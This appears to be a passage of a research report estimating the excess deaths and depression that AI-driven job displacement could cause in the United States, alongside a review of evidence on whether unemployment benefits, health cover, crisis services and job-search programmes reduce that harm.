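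The hazard ratio is the most uncertain input. In the Dutch study, the estimated effect fell by more than a quarter after controlling for the prior health of each firm's workforce. The same reduction here would lower the ratio to 1.12 and the excess deaths to 480. In Pennsylvania, the ratio was about 2.1 in the first year, 1.5 in the next two and 1.2 in the seven after that. At a usual rate of 400 deaths a year, those ratios would add 440, 400 and 560 deaths over the three periods, or 1,400 in all.

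### Three sizes of displacement

The table applies these rates to the job cuts that US employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, and to one million and five million displaced workers. The low estimate, 300 excess deaths per 100,000 workers, combines the Danish death rate with a ratio of 1.12. The high estimate, 1,610 per 100,000, combines the official American death rate with the Pennsylvania ratios.

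| Workers displaced | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142,393 | 430 | 970 | 2,300 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 6,800 | 16,100 |
| 5 million | 15,000 | 34,000 | 80,500 |

These are totals over ten years. In the central case for five million workers, job loss would cause about 3,400 excess deaths a year, in a country where around three million people die annually. The increase would not be noticeable in national statistics, but the toll would be large compared with those of other workplace dangers. For an individual worker, the central estimate means about a one in 150 chance of dying because of the job loss within ten years.

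The low estimate is probably closest for this year's cuts, because some announcements have little to do with AI or will not lead to layoffs. Technology firms also account for 26% of cuts announced this year, according to Blumenfeld, and their staff tend to be young and well educated. However, the count misses AI displacement that employers did not announce, and the formula leaves out young people they never hire.

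### How many people might AI displace?

Forecasts range from almost no effect to unemployment of 20%, which the United States last saw in the 1930s. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 9% of American workers, though the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave a more cautious forecast in an interview with the bank. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions from economists, AI specialists, members of the public and people with a record of accurate forecasting. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic's in-house institute, models the effects of different speeds of automation.

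| Forecaster | Forecast | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 15 million workers displaced, with unemployment up by less than one point in any year | Over ten years |
| Daron Acemoglu | Net job losses of less than 2 to 4% | Within five years |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey | If AI progress is rapid, 6% unemployment and about 10 million fewer jobs | 2050 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change | Unemployment up by 0.1 points | 2030 |
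| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed | 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | Unemployment of 10 to 20% | Within five years of 2025 |

A small rise in unemployment can hide a lot of displacement. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 15 million people displaced over ten years works out to 1.5 million a year. If each of them takes four months to find work, about 500,000 are unemployed because of AI at any one time, adding only 0.3 points to the unemployment rate. But all 15 million would have lost a job, and at the central rate there would be about 100,000 excess deaths among them, spread over some twenty years.

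That figure is probably much too high. Joseph Briggs, who leads the bank's global economics team, says that the United States destroys 29 million jobs in an ordinary year and creates 30 million, so AI would add about 5% to the usual turnover. Many of the people affected would have held their jobs only briefly, and the Dutch study suggests that job loss harms such workers much less.

Goldman Sachs has also changed its forecast within the year. In January its economists expected AI to displace 6 to 7% of workers and to raise unemployment by 0.6 points at its peak, as Fortune (2026) reported. They assumed in both forecasts that AI would raise productivity by 15%, so they must have changed their estimate of how many workers a given productivity gain displaces. They base that estimate on past technologies, and nobody knows whether AI will follow the same pattern.

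The layoffs may come unevenly, because Briggs has found that companies tend to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If half of the 15 million lost their jobs in a two-year recession and each took six months to find work, AI would add about 1.9 million people to the unemployed and 1.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate, at a time when jobs were already scarce.

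In Karger and colleagues' survey, most of the effect appears in labour-force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. The median economist expected it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and to 59.2% if progress is slow. The 4.2-point difference, applied to 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million. These people would not be looking for work, so the economists expected an unemployment rate of only 6%. Some of the 10 million would retire early or never start work, so not all of them belong in the formula as displaced workers.

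The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance of happening by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so they might give a higher number today. Faster progress would still leave the economic effects uncertain. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%.

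Views also differ within Anthropic. Amodei's prediction is the most pessimistic in the table, but Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Both can be right, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was predicting the future.

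It is also hard to predict who will lose their jobs, which matters because the toll depends heavily on their age and sex. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared AI exposure scores with unemployment insurance records from every US state between 2010 and 2020. Individual scores poorly predicted which occupations had more unemployment, and they often contradicted one another. Combining them explained a further 18% of the variation. The records end before today's AI tools existed, so even the combined score may not work as well now.

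### A simulation in which job losses feed on themselves

Most of these forecasts assume that the economy will absorb the shock of AI. *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy that might not. In the simulation, people who lose work spend less, so businesses that don't use AI lose customers and more people lose work.

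The simulation covers Australia from 2023 to 2050. It tracks the population, the amount of capital per worker, the number of people who are unemployed or want more hours than they have (labour underuse), and the rate at which people enter that group. As firms invest in AI, capital per worker grows faster and more people become underused. New jobs take people out of underuse at a rate that the researchers choose. Rising underuse pushes down wages, while rising productivity makes some goods cheaper. What people can afford to buy depends on both:

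C = (ψ / P) / (ω × ρ/ρ₀ + 1 − ω)

Here C is the consumption index, ψ is total disposable income and P is the population. ρ/ρ₀ is the price of the goods that AI makes cheaper, relative to its starting level, and ω is the share of income that people spend on them. If those goods take up half of people's income and become 20% cheaper, the denominator is 0.9. Income per head could then fall by 10% without reducing how much people can buy.

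In Australia, capital per worker grew by an average of 1.8% a year between 1995 and 2023. Occhipinti and colleagues modelled growth of 4%, 7% and 10% a year instead. At 7%, which they call moderate, disposable income per head in 2050 is 26% lower than it would be at 1.8%, and the consumption index is 21% lower. At 4%, consumption is about 7% lower, though the range just includes no change. They also modelled growth of 11% a year, which roughly matches AI replacing a quarter of current work. The rate of job creation would then have to be at least 10.8 times higher to prevent consumption from falling over twenty years.

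There are several reasons to doubt these numbers. Growth of 7% a year for 27 years multiplies capital per worker by more than six, compared with 1.6 at the historical rate, so "moderate" understates the growth. The researchers assumed the curve that links capital to job loss, and no country yet has data that could show whether its shape is right. They ran the simulation 200 times, varying four other inputs, so the resulting ranges leave out uncertainty about the curve.

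The treatment of income is a bigger problem. Occhipinti and colleagues calculate it from the number of people in work and their wages, with a fixed adjustment for benefits and investment income. A sixfold rise in capital per worker would normally produce large profits, but nobody in the simulation receives them. If those profits went to a few rich people who saved most of them, spending could still fall. But they could also fund higher benefits or services that employ people. Leaving them out makes a fall in consumption much more likely.

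The published summary is also misleading about the main result. It gives the rise in underuse as a doubling of the current level, but the table in the preprint, *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (2024), compares the 7% case with the simulation's 2050 figure without an AI boom. That baseline of about 2.8 million people is pessimistic, since it is already nearly double the 1.4 million of 2023. The 7% case therefore ends with about 5.5 million, nearly four times the 2023 level.

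By contrast, Briggs thinks that creating jobs 5% faster would be enough to reabsorb everyone whom AI displaces in his forecast. The two conclusions differ partly because he counts all new jobs, including those that replace old ones, and expects far less displacement. But the gap shows how much these estimates depend on untested assumptions.

Occhipinti and colleagues say they wanted to show that a tipping point is possible, not to find where it lies. Their simulation shows that it is possible, but is weak evidence that AI will reach one. It also estimates effects only on income and consumption, not on illness or deaths.

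Reduced spending could lead to further job losses and raise the toll. *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* describes how displaced professionals could compete for lower-paid jobs and cut their spending, while workers who still have good jobs also spend less because they are worried. Suppose that for every ten people whom AI displaces, another three lose their jobs because of reduced spending. If AI displaced one million workers, 1.3 million people would lose their jobs in total, and the central estimate would rise from 6,800 excess deaths to about 8,800. Such a recession might also prevent some deaths in the rest of the population, as past ones have, but that would not help the people who lost their jobs.

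### Depression

Far more people would become depressed than would die. About 8% of American adults have a major depressive episode in a given year. In Sterud and colleagues' meta-analysis, unemployed people's mental health was on average 0.19 standard deviations worse than that of employed people. If distress follows a bell curve and unemployment shifts the whole curve by that amount, the share with depression would rise from 8% to about 11%, or roughly 3,200 more people for every 100,000 out of work. The meta-analysis's margin of error implies a range of about 1,300 to 5,200. The calculation is also rough because the meta-analysis measured symptoms, not diagnoses.

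On the same basis, there would be about 4,600 additional cases of depression among the workers in this year's AI-attributed cuts, 32,000 among one million displaced workers and 160,000 among five million. These estimates apply only while people are out of work. If they take six months on average to find a job and then recover, 100,000 displaced workers would have about 1,600 additional years of depression between them. The total would be higher if some stayed ill after returning to work, or if it included the months of worry before the layoff.

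### What the losses are worth

Governments put a money value on deaths so that they can compare the cost of a policy with the lives it would save. They do not try to price any particular person's life. Economists estimate the value from how much people accept for taking small risks, often by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,300 a year for a job with a 1-in-10,000 higher annual risk of death. Together they receive an extra $13 million a year, and on average one more of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million.

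The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023. At that rate, 680 excess deaths would be a loss of about $9 billion, or $90,000 per displaced worker. A worker on $60,000 a year who takes a lasting pay cut of 15%, as the Pennsylvania men did, also loses $90,000 over ten years. The two sums overlap because people value staying alive partly for what they will earn and spend.

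Another method values each year of life lost. The displaced Finnish men who died within twenty years lost about 21 years each. At $250,000 a year, the main value in Finkelstein and colleagues' study of recessions, the total for the 680 deaths is about $3.6 billion, or $36,000 per displaced worker. At $100,000 a year, it is $14,000 per worker. The choice of method alone therefore changes the estimate by a factor of six, which is more than the difference between the low and high estimates of deaths.

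The same approach can include depression. If a year of depression is as bad as losing 0.3 of a healthy year, the 1,600 years of illness amount to a loss of about $120 million, or $1,200 per displaced worker. If each of the 3,200 cases lasted five years instead of six months, the loss per worker would rise to $12,000. Depression therefore adds little to the total if people recover when they find work, but a good deal if they don't.

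### Would displaced office workers fare like the people in the studies?

The central estimate covers office staff as well as factory workers, because Zellers and colleagues included everyone who had worked for at least two years at a private company with ten or more staff. But AI displacement could be more or less harmful than the Finnish layoffs.

Some workers may lose their occupation along with their job, and the harm might then last longer. The usual death rate roughly doubles over a decade in middle age, so if 4,000 of the 100,000 workers would normally die in the first ten years, about 8,000 would die in the next ten, for a total of 12,000. The Finnish ratio over twenty years was 1.12, which gives 1,440 excess deaths. If the ratio stayed at 1.17 for all twenty years, there would be 2,040. But many of the factory jobs that disappeared in Pennsylvania never came back, and the risk still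 faded, so the existing studies may already capture much of this harm.

Many people may also be looking for work at once. *Occupational mobility and automation* points out that this can affect occupations AI does not threaten directly. If software replaces statistical technicians, some may have the skills to retrain as childcare workers, and existing childcare workers would then face more competition. Danish closures did more harm where local unemployment was high. But the ratio of 1.17 comes from a slump in which Finnish unemployment passed 20%, and people who lost their jobs in 1994 had no increase in risk. For displacement at today's American unemployment rate of 4%, that ratio is more likely to be too high than too low.

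Professionals may suffer more from job loss because their career is a larger part of who they are. The evidence is mostly interviews and does not show how large the effect on health might be. Even a much higher mortality ratio might not raise the number of excess deaths, because graduates are healthier to begin with. If only 200 of every 100,000 would normally die each year, a ratio of 1.25 gives 500 excess deaths, fewer than the 680 in the central case. The usual ratio of 1.17 gives 340. Savings should also help, and if they prevented a quarter of the harm, the 340 would fall to about 255.

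Where the jobs are lost could matter more than any of this. The formula counts deaths only among people who lose their jobs, whereas the American study of robots measured deaths across whole areas. Its results imply about 2,400 deaths a year for every 100,000 middle-aged men whom robots put out of work, compared with about 90 from the formula at a ratio of 1.17. The robot estimate is probably too high, but if even a fraction of the gap is real, the decline of whole towns did far more harm than the layoffs themselves. Office jobs are mostly in cities with other employers, which is the best reason to hope that AI displacement would do less damage than robots did.

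Gradual change should reduce the number of people displaced. In the Goldman Sachs interviews, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson compares AI to a rising tide that workers can see coming, not a crashing wave. If employers cut half of the jobs by not replacing people who retire or resign, the 680 deaths fall to 340. But a shrinking occupation may also harm the people who stay in it. The Swedish study of declining occupations found that workers in them had a risk of death at least 5% higher. If that result is right, an occupation of one million people with a usual death rate of 400 per 100,000 a year would have 2,000 more deaths over ten years, even if nobody were laid off. Displacing 100,000 of these workers would add 680.

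Unemployment also seems to hurt less when it is common, but longer job searches could outweigh that benefit. Suppose less stigma cut the effect on mental health by a third, from 3,200 additional cases of depression per 100,000 unemployed people to 2,100. If people also took twelve months to find work instead of six because so many others were looking, the total additional time spent depressed would rise from 1,600 years to 2,100. It would fall only if the search took less than about nine months.

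## Do unemployment benefits and health cover save lives?

Governments have limited control over how fast AI displaces workers, but they can limit how much income those workers lose and help them afford a doctor. More generous unemployment insurance probably prevents some of the suicides that follow mass layoffs. Much less is known about whether it prevents deaths from heart disease and other illnesses, which are far more numerous than suicides. Health cover saves lives among poor adults, but displaced workers are more likely to die early even in countries with universal cover.

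### Benefits and suicide after mass layoffs

American states set their own maximum weekly benefit, and the amounts differ widely. In 2010 Alabama paid at most $200 a week and Massachusetts $721. Hill and colleagues used these differences to test whether benefits soften the effect of layoffs on deaths. They took every quarter from 1995 to 2010 in 3,071 counties and picked out the mass layoffs, in which at least 50 people from one private employer claimed benefits within five weeks. They then counted suicides and drug deaths among people aged 25 to 54 in the following quarter. Their equation is roughly:

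mₐₜ = δ₁Bₐₜ + δ₂Lₐₜ + δ₃(Bₐₜ × Lₐₜ) + terms for place and time

mₐₜ is the number of deaths per 100,000 people in county a in quarter t, and Bₐₜ is the state's maximum weekly benefit in hundreds of dollars. Lₐₜ equals 1 if the county had a mass layoff in the previous quarter and 0 otherwise. The coefficient δ₂ is the rise in deaths after a layoff, and δ₃ is how much each additional $100 of benefit changes that rise. The remaining terms control for the county's usual death rate, its demographics, and anything that affected the whole state that year or the whole country that quarter.

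For suicide, δ₂ is 0.23 and δ₃ is −0.06, against a usual rate of 3.8 per 100,000 each quarter. Hill and colleagues conclude that $100 more in maximum weekly benefit offsets over a quarter of the rise in suicides. But 0.23 is the rise that the equation predicts where benefits are zero, and no state pays nothing. At the benefits that states did pay, the prediction is quite different:

| Maximum weekly benefit | Predicted change in suicides per 100,000 people in the quarter after a layoff |
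|---|---|
| None | +0.23 |
| $200 (Alabama, 2010) | +0.11 |
| $354 (average, 1995–2010) | +0.02 |
| $721 (Massachusetts, 2010) | −0.20 |

The last row implies that layoffs prevent suicides in Massachusetts, which is not believable, so the protection probably levels off as benefits rise. A safer reading is that layoffs raised suicides in states with low benefits but hardly raised them in states with average benefits.

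The size of the effect is plausible. Hill and colleagues calculate that the average county would have 3.9 additional suicides a year if there were no benefits, and that about 4,700 of its workers claim benefits after mass layoffs. If all those deaths were among the people laid off, the rate would be 83 per 100,000, and about 40 at Alabama's benefit level. The Danish study of plant closures implies a rate of about 35 in the first year. Even at the highest of these rates, fewer than 1 in 1,000 laid-off workers would die by suicide, and the layoff would be only one of several causes of those deaths.

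Both the rise and the protection were concentrated among men and among people aged 45 to 54. Hill and colleagues found no clear effect on women, or on people under 25 or over 55.

### What else could explain the result

The timing supports a causal reading. Suicides rose in the quarter after a layoff and then returned to normal. They did not rise in the three quarters before the layoff or in the quarter when it happened, and benefits made a difference only in the quarter when suicides rose. A general decline in a county's economy would be unlikely to cause such a brief rise.

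But as in the study of robots, generous states may also protect people in other ways, such as through better mental health services. The controls for each state and year account for anything that raises or lowers suicide across a whole state, but not for anything that makes layoffs more harmful in one state than in another.

The way officials count layoffs could also make them look less harmful in states with generous benefits. A layoff enters the data only if at least 50 people claim benefits, and people have more reason to claim where benefits are higher, so milder layoffs might reach the threshold in those states. Hill and colleagues found no link between a state's maximum benefit and its counties' layoff rates, which makes this bias less likely.

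The result for cancer is the most troubling. Layoffs appeared to add 0.42 cancer deaths per 100,000 people in the next quarter, and each additional $100 of benefit appeared to prevent 0.15. Both figures are larger than those for suicide. A layoff cannot give someone a cancer that kills within three months, though it might hasten the death of someone already very ill. Hill and colleagues suggest the result may be due to chance, since they tested many causes of death, and they found no such pattern for heart or respiratory disease. But if the method can produce a false result for cancer, it could have done so for suicide too.

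*Do Generous Unemployment Benefit Programs Reduce Suicide Rates?* (Cylus, Glymour and Avendano, 2014) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, comparing US states from 1968 to 2008. For each percentage point that unemployment rose, there were 0.16 more suicides a year per 100,000 people of working age, and the increase was smaller where benefits were higher. The main estimate implies that benefits 10% above average offset about 30% of the increase.

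That estimate is probably too high. When Cylus and colleagues analysed men and women separately, the protective effect was less than half as large for each sex, and either result could have been due to chance. The effect on the whole population should lie between the two. Using the separate estimates, 10% higher benefits would offset only about a tenth of the increase in suicides. In a state with five million people of working age, a five-point rise in unemployment would mean about 45 more suicides a year, and the higher benefits would prevent between 4 and 14 of them.

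Poor health can itself lead to unemployment, which also makes unemployment rates a weaker basis for the comparison than layoffs. The review *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* finds that research on unemployment benefits is limited but suggests they protect against suicide. Benefits probably do prevent some suicides after layoffs, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

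### Why overdoses seem to respond less

Hill and colleagues found no clear effect of benefits on overdose deaths, though they report it as no effect. With few controls they found an effect, but it shrank and became statistically unclear once they allowed for conditions in each state and year. Their final estimate is that each $100 of benefit reduces overdose deaths by 0.05 per 100,000 people, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.05. That is almost the same as the estimate for suicide, but less precise.

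In *Unemployment Insurance and Opioid Overdose*, Wu and Evangelist (2022) found that layoffs were more strongly linked to opioid deaths where unemployment benefits were less generous. They used yearly deaths from 1999 to 2012 and measured generosity as the maximum weekly benefit multiplied by the number of weeks for which states paid it, which averaged $12,410. Where that total was about $3,600 below average, each additional percentage point of the labour force laid off over two years was associated with 0.64 more opioid deaths per 100,000 people aged 25 to 54, a rise of about 6.5%. At average benefits, layoffs and opioid deaths were not strongly linked.

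One of Wu and Evangelist's checks is persuasive. More generous benefits made almost no difference to the link between opioid deaths and other kinds of unemployment, where fewer people qualify for payments. If the protection came from some other feature of generous states, those people should have been protected too. But the estimate fell by 40% when Wu and Evangelist allowed each state its own trend, and they acknowledge that their results may fall short of strict causal evidence.

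More recent research is consistent with this. Silvia Martins and colleagues at Columbia University found fewer fatal overdoses between 2014 and 2020 in states where benefits replaced more of a worker's pay, according to HealthDay's *Reduction in Drug-Related Overdoses Associated With Unemployment Insurance* (2024). The link may not be causal, because states that replace more pay may also treat addiction better.

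If unemployment benefits do affect suicide more than overdose, the most likely reason is timing. Bills and benefits both arrive within weeks of a layoff. Wu and Evangelist cite an estimate that unemployment insurance saved 1.3 million American households from foreclosure during the Great Recession. Losing a home can worsen a crisis that is already building, so a payment that prevents it could help immediately. Addiction, by contrast, usually develops over years and depends heavily on which drugs are available.

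Benefits can also raise or lower drug use. They may relieve the stress that leads people to use opioids, but they also help people pay for the drugs, and workers who keep their health insurance can more easily get prescriptions. These effects may partly cancel out.

Dow, Godøy and colleagues, in *Can Economic Policies Reduce Deaths of Despair?*, found that wage policies also reduced suicides but had no significant effect on deaths from drugs or alcohol. They studied changes in state minimum wages and in the earned income tax credit, which tops up the income of low-paid working households. Among adults with little education, raising the minimum wage by 10% reduced suicides not involving drugs by 2.7%, and raising the tax credit by 10% reduced them by 3.0%. They estimate that both increases together would prevent more than 700 suicides a year, roughly 1.5% of the American total.

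Neither policy pays anything to someone with no job. They would help displaced workers who end up in low-paid work, such as a call-centre agent who takes a job in a shop, but not an accountant whose salary drops from $90,000 to $60,000.

### Do longer benefits keep people out of work?

The main objection to generous benefits is that people who receive them take longer to find a job. A new job is the best-documented route to recovery, so longer benefits could in principle do more harm than good.

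In Austria, workers with enough experience get 39 weeks of unemployment benefits if they are 40 or older when they lose their job, and 30 weeks if they are younger. People just under and just over 40 are otherwise much alike, so comparing them is a good way to isolate the effect of longer benefits. Ahammer and Packham's *Effects of Unemployment Insurance Duration on Mental and Physical Health* does this with health and employment records from the state of Upper Austria for 2003 to 2013. According to the version published in 2023, the extra nine weeks lengthened the average spell out of work by only four days. Women entitled to the longer benefits were 0.9 percentage points less likely to get antidepressants, a fall of 11%, and 0.5 points less likely to get opioids. There was little evidence of any effect for men.

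The earlier estimate of about 3,200 additional cases of depression per 100,000 unemployed people implies that four more days without a job would add a total of about 35 years of depression among 100,000 workers. The longer benefits reduced the number of women taking antidepressants in the nine months after losing their jobs by about 900 per 100,000. The two figures measure different things, but the gain looks much larger than the harm, at least for women.

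Ahammer and Packham attribute the improvement to a mix of income and better jobs. Women with longer benefits were more likely to change occupation and found better-paid work, and the gains were concentrated among women from physically demanding or low-skilled jobs. If AI forces people to change occupation, more time to search could be especially valuable. But a 40-year-old worker in Upper Austria was searching in a labour market that still had better jobs.

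Job loss was more harmful in Brazil. *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024) found that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were 23% more likely to die over the following eight years, which amounts to about 24 additional deaths a year per 100,000 men. More than half of these deaths were from accidents, assaults and other external causes, which kill far more people in Brazil than in most countries. Women's mortality did not rise, although they lost about the same share of their income.

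Amorim and colleagues tested the effect of benefits using a rule that bars people from claiming again within 16 months of the layoff behind their last claim. Men who lost their jobs just after the 16 months were up received three to five months of benefits, while those who lost them just before received none. In the first year, benefits cut hospital stays from external causes among men over 35 by about 60%, or roughly 110 stays per 100,000 men. Benefits also reduced time in formal work over that year by 16%, according to slides the researchers presented in 2025.

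The evidence that unemployment benefits prevented deaths in Brazil is only suggestive, and the benefits made no clear difference to hospital stays for illness. The protection appeared only in the older group, and a result found in only one part of a sample is more likely to be due to chance. Still, the improvement lasted only about as long as the payments, as one would expect if the money caused it.

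Extended benefits can also do harm when older workers use them to leave work for good. In *Fatal Attraction*, Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues studied an Austrian reform that let older workers in some regions stop work three years earlier than elsewhere. Men who stopped a year earlier because of the reform had a 6.8% higher risk of premature death, while women had no significant increase. This harm does not cancel the gains from giving people nine more weeks to look for work at 40, which is a very different policy from paying several years of benefits before a pension.

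Benefits also help people in ways that don't show up in death records. In *Quantifying the Benefits of Social Insurance*, Kuka (2018) found that more generous American benefits led more people to keep health insurance and use medical care, and led people to rate their own health better when unemployment was high. Her draft reports no effect on risky behaviour, but Wu and Evangelist cite her research as showing more frequent binge drinking among the unemployed.

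### The cost of each death prevented

Hill and colleagues estimate that adding $100 a week to benefits would cost an average county $6.1 million a year and prevent about one suicide. That is $5.8 million per death prevented, well below the $13.2 million value of a statistical life.

The calculation counts only people who claim after mass layoffs, and a state cannot raise its maximum benefit for them alone. If they were a fifth of the people who received more, and nobody else's risk changed, each death prevented would cost $29 million. But only workers who had earned enough to reach the old maximum would receive more, so the total would be less than $100 per claimant. Most of the money would also go to families who need it, so it is a different kind of cost from spending on a machine or a road.

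By the same calculation, paying one million workers displaced by AI an extra $100 a week for 13 weeks would cost $1.3 billion. The Danish rate implies about 350 additional suicides among these workers in the first year. Preventing a quarter of them would save about 90 lives, at $14 million each. If the payments prevented 5% of all 6,800 excess deaths in the central estimate, they would save 340 lives, at under $4 million each.

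The most important unanswered question in this research is whether benefits prevent deaths from heart disease or cancer. No study has followed people with higher and lower benefits long enough to find out. A few months of payments may not be enough, because the pay losses in Pennsylvania lasted for years after any benefits had run out.

### Unconditional cash

If lost income is what harms people, regular payments with no conditions should also help. The largest American trial of such payments, run by the non-profit OpenResearch with some of its funding from Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 people $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), by Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, found that people who got the larger sum had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but that these gains had disappeared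 by the second. The researchers could rule out even very small improvements in mental health by then, and in physical health throughout.

The trial found a much smaller effect on health than expected from the usual link between income and health, which counts against the explanation that lost pay causes most of the excess deaths. But the participants were 21 to 40 years old, most had jobs, and the money added to their income instead of replacing a lost wage. Losing $1,000 a month that pays the mortgage may harm health far more than gaining $1,000 improves it. The trial's three years were also too short to show an effect on deaths at those ages.

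Finland's experiment is closer to the situation of displaced workers. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. This was about the same as basic unemployment benefit, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of removing conditions, not paying more. At the end, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group, and reported less mental strain. They also worked about six more days in the second year.

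The finding on wellbeing is weaker than it sounds because only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, and people who were pleased with the payments may have been more likely to respond. Researchers also asked about wellbeing only once, so it is unclear whether the gains would have faded as they did in the United States. The trials give little reason to think that cash alone would undo the harm of displacement, but they do not show that replacing a lost wage is useless. Cash might matter most to young people who have never been hired, since they usually cannot claim unemployment insurance.

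### Losing health insurance with the job

About half of Americans get health insurance through an employer, so a layoff can also end a family's cover. A federal law, COBRA, generally lets people who worked for firms with 20 or more staff stay on the plan for up to 18 months, but they must pay the full premium plus a 2% fee. Based on the average premiums that the research organisation KFF reported for 2025, that is about $790 a month for one person and $2,300 for a family. Few people can easily pay that out of unemployment benefits.

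The alternatives are subsidised private plans and Medicaid, and Congress has made both harder to use. The larger subsidies it introduced in 2021 expired at the end of 2025, and households with incomes above four times the poverty line then lost their subsidy. Eligibility for a subsidy depends on income over the whole year, so a well-paid worker who loses a job in autumn may not qualify. A single person on $100,000 who is laid off at the end of August has already earned about $67,000, above the $62,600 limit for 2026 cover, and would pay full price until January.

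Medicaid covers nearly all poor adults in the 40 states that have expanded it, but in most of the others, adults without children get nothing however poor they are. The budget law of July 2025 requires most adults covered by the expansion to show 80 hours a month of work, training, study or community service. States must apply this rule by January 2027 unless the federal government gives them more time. Looking for a job does not count by itself. States can ask to exempt counties where unemployment is at least 8%, or one and a half times the national rate, which would be 6% at present. A displaced worker in a city with 4% unemployment would not qualify for that exemption. People who lose Medicaid for failing to meet the requirement cannot get subsidies for a private plan either.

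Evidence that health cover improves mental health comes from Oregon, which in 2008 had more applicants for Medicaid than places and drew names at random. After about two years, Medicaid had reduced the share of people who screened positive for depression from 30% to 21%, although blood pressure and cholesterol did not clearly improve. Suicide is too rare for an experiment of that size to measure an effect on it. *Association of State Medicaid Expansion Status With Rates of Suicide* (Patel et al., 2022) found that suicide rates rose more slowly in states that expanded Medicaid than in states that did not, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

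The evidence on deaths from all causes is stronger. In *Saved by Medicaid*, Wyse and Meyer (2025) linked records for millions of low-income adults and found that Medicaid expansions reduced their death rate by 2.5%. They estimate that this saved about 27,400 lives between 2010 and 2022, at a cost of $5.4 million per life. That is close to the cost of preventing a suicide through higher unemployment benefits on the more favourable assumptions, but the Medicaid estimate is based on many more deaths.

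The people in these studies were poor, and many had gone without insurance for years. A laid-off office worker who is uninsured for four months would probably gain less from Medicaid, unless they were already ill or needed regular medication. A gap in treatment could quickly harm someone who takes antidepressants or has heart disease.

Losing health insurance cannot explain most of the harm of job loss, though. Danish and Finnish workers who lost their jobs kept their health care and still died at higher rates. In Brazil, where public hospitals treat everyone free of charge, Amorim and colleagues found that the loss of private insurance explained only 3 to 8% of the increase in men's hospital stays. Health cover is worth having for other reasons, and most people reach treatment for depression through it, but it would leave much of the additional risk in place.

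### Help for people in crisis

Higher benefits slightly reduce risk across everyone who is laid off, whereas crisis services reach the few people in immediate danger. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988, the national crisis line, at any hour. The best-supported help is fairly simple, with hospital staff writing a safety plan with each patient and telephoning afterwards until the patient is in regular care. Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied this approach among 1,640 patients who had come to emergency departments at veterans' hospitals because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Over six months, 3.0% of patients at hospitals that used it had further suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at hospitals that gave the usual care.

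That is 23 fewer people in every 1,000, a far larger reduction than benefits could achieve among laid-off workers in general, because the patients' risk was already much higher. The hospitals were not chosen at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

Few studies have tested crisis services for people whose troubles began with a lost job. HOPE, a British pilot trial, offered several sessions with an adviser to people who came to hospital in distress over money, work or benefits. The adviser helped them deal with creditors and claims. The trial's 19 participants were enough to show that such a service can run, but too few to show whether it works. The idea deserves a full trial because safety plans don't address financial problems such as unpaid rent.

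Most people who are struggling after a layoff never go to a hospital, but a large share of them file for benefits. Claims staff could ask how people are coping and mention the crisis line at very little cost. In most states, however, only a fraction of unemployed people file, and they increasingly do so online, so relying on the benefits office would miss many of those at risk.

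## Do job programmes and counselling restore health?

Some job programmes temporarily improve mental health, mainly among people who are already anxious or lack confidence. Much less is known about physical health and deaths, because most evaluations measure jobs and wages but not health. The trials that measured mental health tested a one-week job-search workshop, support for people with mental illness, and jobs created for the long-term unemployed.

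### A week of job-search training

Researchers at the University of Michigan designed the workshop, called JOBS II, to help people find good jobs and to prevent depression. Vinokur, Price and Schul (1995), in *Impact of the JOBS Intervention on Unemployed Workers*, tested it on 1,801 people recruited at four state unemployment offices in 1991, who had lost a job about four weeks earlier on average. The researchers left out people whose symptoms already suggested a depressive episode and sent them a list of clinics. They invited 1,249 people, chosen at random, to the workshop and posted the other 552 a short booklet of job-search tips.

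The workshop took five mornings in one week, in groups of about 16 people. A man and a woman led it, both out of work and trained for 240 hours. The British edition of the manual, *UK JOBS II* (Meehan, Birkin and colleagues, 2015), describes the sessions. On the first morning participants list their strengths and look at hiring from the employer's side. On the second they practise describing their skills with concrete examples and answering doubts about their work history. The third covers finding vacancies through friends and acquaintances, and the fourth CVs, interview questions and telephoning employers. On the last morning they rehearse whole interviews and plan for rejection.

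Participants also keep practising what the manual calls inoculation against setbacks. For example, someone might admit they are too afraid of rejection to phone an employer. The group suggests ways round the problem, the person commits to trying one, and they review how it went. Meehan and colleagues think this process matters more than the tips.

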